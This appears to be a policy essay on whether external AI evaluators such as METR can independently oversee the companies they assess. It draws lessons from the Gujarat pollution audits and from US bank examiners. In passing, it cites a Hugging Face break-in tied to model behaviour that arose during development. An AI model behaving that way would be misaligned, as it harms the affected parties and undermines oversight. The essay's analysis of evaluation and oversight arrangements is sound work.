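Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Of the auditors' readings at these plants, 29% falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new rules cut false readings of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and auditors working under them reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

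Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Under the old rules, a plant could hire an auditor who would write down the numbers it wanted, so taking away any right to edit or block the audit would have changed very little.

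### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. They also have some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

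Central funding would be the easiest part to copy, since AI companies could pay into a pool that someone else manages. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and they have different specialities. But a government or an independent board could still choose among the qualified organisations.

Repeat measurements might work better for AI than for factories in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. A second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the hacking tasks and see whether the score was similar. It would need the same access as the first, though. Many of the most important findings are also judgements that no instrument can check, such as METR's opinion that the risk from a model is low. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other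 on such questions could reward them for following the consensus.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn how much they were polluting. Few readers of an AI evaluation have comparable power over the developer, so the experiment is better evidence that new incentives for evaluators would make reports more honest than that they would make models safer. Even the gain in honesty would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because METR publishes its reasoning and takes no fee from the companies, while some of the Gujarat auditors apparently weren't taking readings.

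### Who pays

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no fees from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, which can be worth a lot of money in an investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in credits for AI models on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That is less than 1% of what METR had just raised, so it could probably afford to pay for its own use of released models, which would remove one objection to its independence.

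METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast it could use the models, a practical problem that money would not have solved. OpenAI agreed, raising the limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. A company that wanted to hinder an investigation could refuse, and the evaluator would get through less of the evidence.

Anthropic has a more conventional commercial relationship with Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Anthropic says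 pooled or government funding would be better but neither exists yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. A report that discouraged companies from using Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's business, even if Anthropic never complained.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's billion, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue a year. But in 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen got less than 1% of its revenue from the energy company Enron and still approved Enron's misleading accounts. Enron was a very important client to Andersen's Houston office, which handled the work, and Anthropic could matter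 as much to the people at Faculty.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its funding arrangement isn't ideal. But a company prepared to spend $1 billion on evaluation could help set up the funding pool it says is missing, and the money would pay for just as much work.

Donations can create conflicts too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement involving BP and Shell. The comparison is fair with regard to perception, but the donors' interests are mixed. Someone with a stake in an AI company might want reassuring reports, while someone who gives to AI safety because they fear AI might want alarming ones. Either influence is probably weaker than that of a client paying for the report.

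### Who chooses, and who can end access

Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, and OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can benefit from choosing its own evaluators without bribing them. If it keeps inviting back those it finds easiest to work with, lenient evaluators will get more of the work, even if every evaluator reports exactly what it believes.

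American banking shows the risk of an overseer depending on fees from the companies it oversees. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal status to be supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision instead of a stricter regulator. The office had a reason to attract lenders because it depended on their fees. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

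A company can also end an evaluator's access or choose not to renew it. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research lasts four months, so OpenAI could end the relationship by letting the pilot expire. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Apollo's reports had influenced the decision. Companies can have good reasons for restricting access. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could exclude an evaluator because of such an incident, or use the incident as an excuse.

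METR has some protection because it is well known. If Anthropic revoked METR's access after publicly promising it, the press would certainly notice. A smaller, lesser-known evaluator might lose its access without anyone writing about it.

### Where staff work, and where they work next

There is a strong case for putting evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which is hard to judge from outside.

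People find it harder to criticise colleagues they see every day. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices.

Evaluators may want to work for Anthropic one day, and one member of the METR team that assessed the company's research received a job offer from it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Under its checklist, evaluators state whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no. METR disclosed the offer anyway, but an evaluator that only followed the checklist might not have.

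The question also misses people who recently left a company. Bak-Coleman notes that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention this. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

A longer disclosure period would be an easy improvement. Banning former employees altogether would do more harm, because someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows where to look for problems. Evaluators could instead ban job talks during an assessment and require a waiting period afterwards. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving the regulator before they can take a job with a bank they supervised.

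A conflict of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment on that ground. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI could easily dismiss a critical report from Goodfire, which is a good reason to avoid such ties even when they are harmless.

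Under its policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible, but it is odd that METR itself decides what outsiders would think of it.

### Bank examiners

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's policy on embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the government examiners who work inside large banks as a precedent.

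US bank examiners have far more power than METR. They can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a risky practice, fine it and remove its executives. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell Anthropic and the public, but it can't order anyone to do anything.

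Unlike bank examiners, AI evaluators can publish their conclusions. METR, for example, can do so even if Anthropic dislikes what it concludes. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public may not learn about a bank's problems until it fails.

Even with legal powers, the examiners deferred to banks. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim's internal report found that some staff thought supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and so less forceful in finding problems and following them up. It also described employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and findings that were watered down to reach consensus. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks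 on the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, a senior examiner called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the team then raised its concerns with Goldman rather gently.

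The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings, and courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman. The case is weaker evidence than Beim's report, in which the New York Fed's own staff described the problem. But Goldman did not pay or choose these examiners and had no right to edit their reports. If they still deferred to the banks, it may be enough to weaken a report that examiners work alongside the people they supervise, under managers who dislike conflict. Examiners also need bankers to explain complicated trades, which is hard to compel by law, and METR's staff need Anthropic's engineers in much the same way.

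### Gyges's case against METR

The blogger SE Gyges attacked the bank comparison four days after Amodei's pledge appeared in the press. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues flatly that it is not, for several reasons.

The most serious criticism is that METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. The two organisations have social ties and a history of shared money. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the research centre from which METR emerged. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but points to $10 million METR received from a Coefficient-funded programme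 at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits to having no proof.

METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges thinks the comparison with bank regulators is so misleading that it amounts to sabotaging real regulation, and blames METR for not correcting it.

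Some of this is unfair to METR. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and it has repeated similar warnings since. Gyges also wrote before METR published its first reports under the new access, which revealed that Anthropic's private risk report was less reassuring than the public one. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its friends happy would probably not have revealed that.

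This candour doesn't fully answer the argument, because METR has agreed each time that the risk was low. METR may well be right, but readers can't tell from its record how it would behave if it disagreed.

The other reply is that the United States has no public body with the powers Gyges wants. In 2026, the realistic alternatives to METR were no resident evaluator or one that Anthropic paid. That gave METR a good reason to accept the work, but it does little to support Anthropic's comparison of METR to a bank regulator. Gyges is right about the comparison, and it matters because politicians who believe that AI companies are already under something like bank supervision may see less need to create it.

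### Proposed remedies

Some improvements don't need a law. METR could adopt Gyges's suggestion of hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Companies could agree to give notice and a public reason before ending an evaluator's access. Gyges also suggests that Anthropic sign a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers that go beyond publication. The contract could, for example, let the auditor keep its access until it finished a report. But the company would still write the terms and could decline to sign another contract.

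In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

A law like this could fix the two biggest weaknesses in the current arrangement. Companies could no longer end outside evaluation when it became inconvenient, and alarming findings would reach someone with the power to act on them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes rules for its own industry, though these rules would also restrict Anthropic.

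Much would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. Gujarat had compulsory audits and a regulator that could shut plants down, but auditors still filed false readings because the plants hired them. If Congress required every developer to have a resident evaluator but let each developer pick and pay its own, it would copy the system that Duflo and colleagues found to be corrupt. A levy on developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators and a second team repeating some of their tests, would be much closer to the version of the audits that worked.
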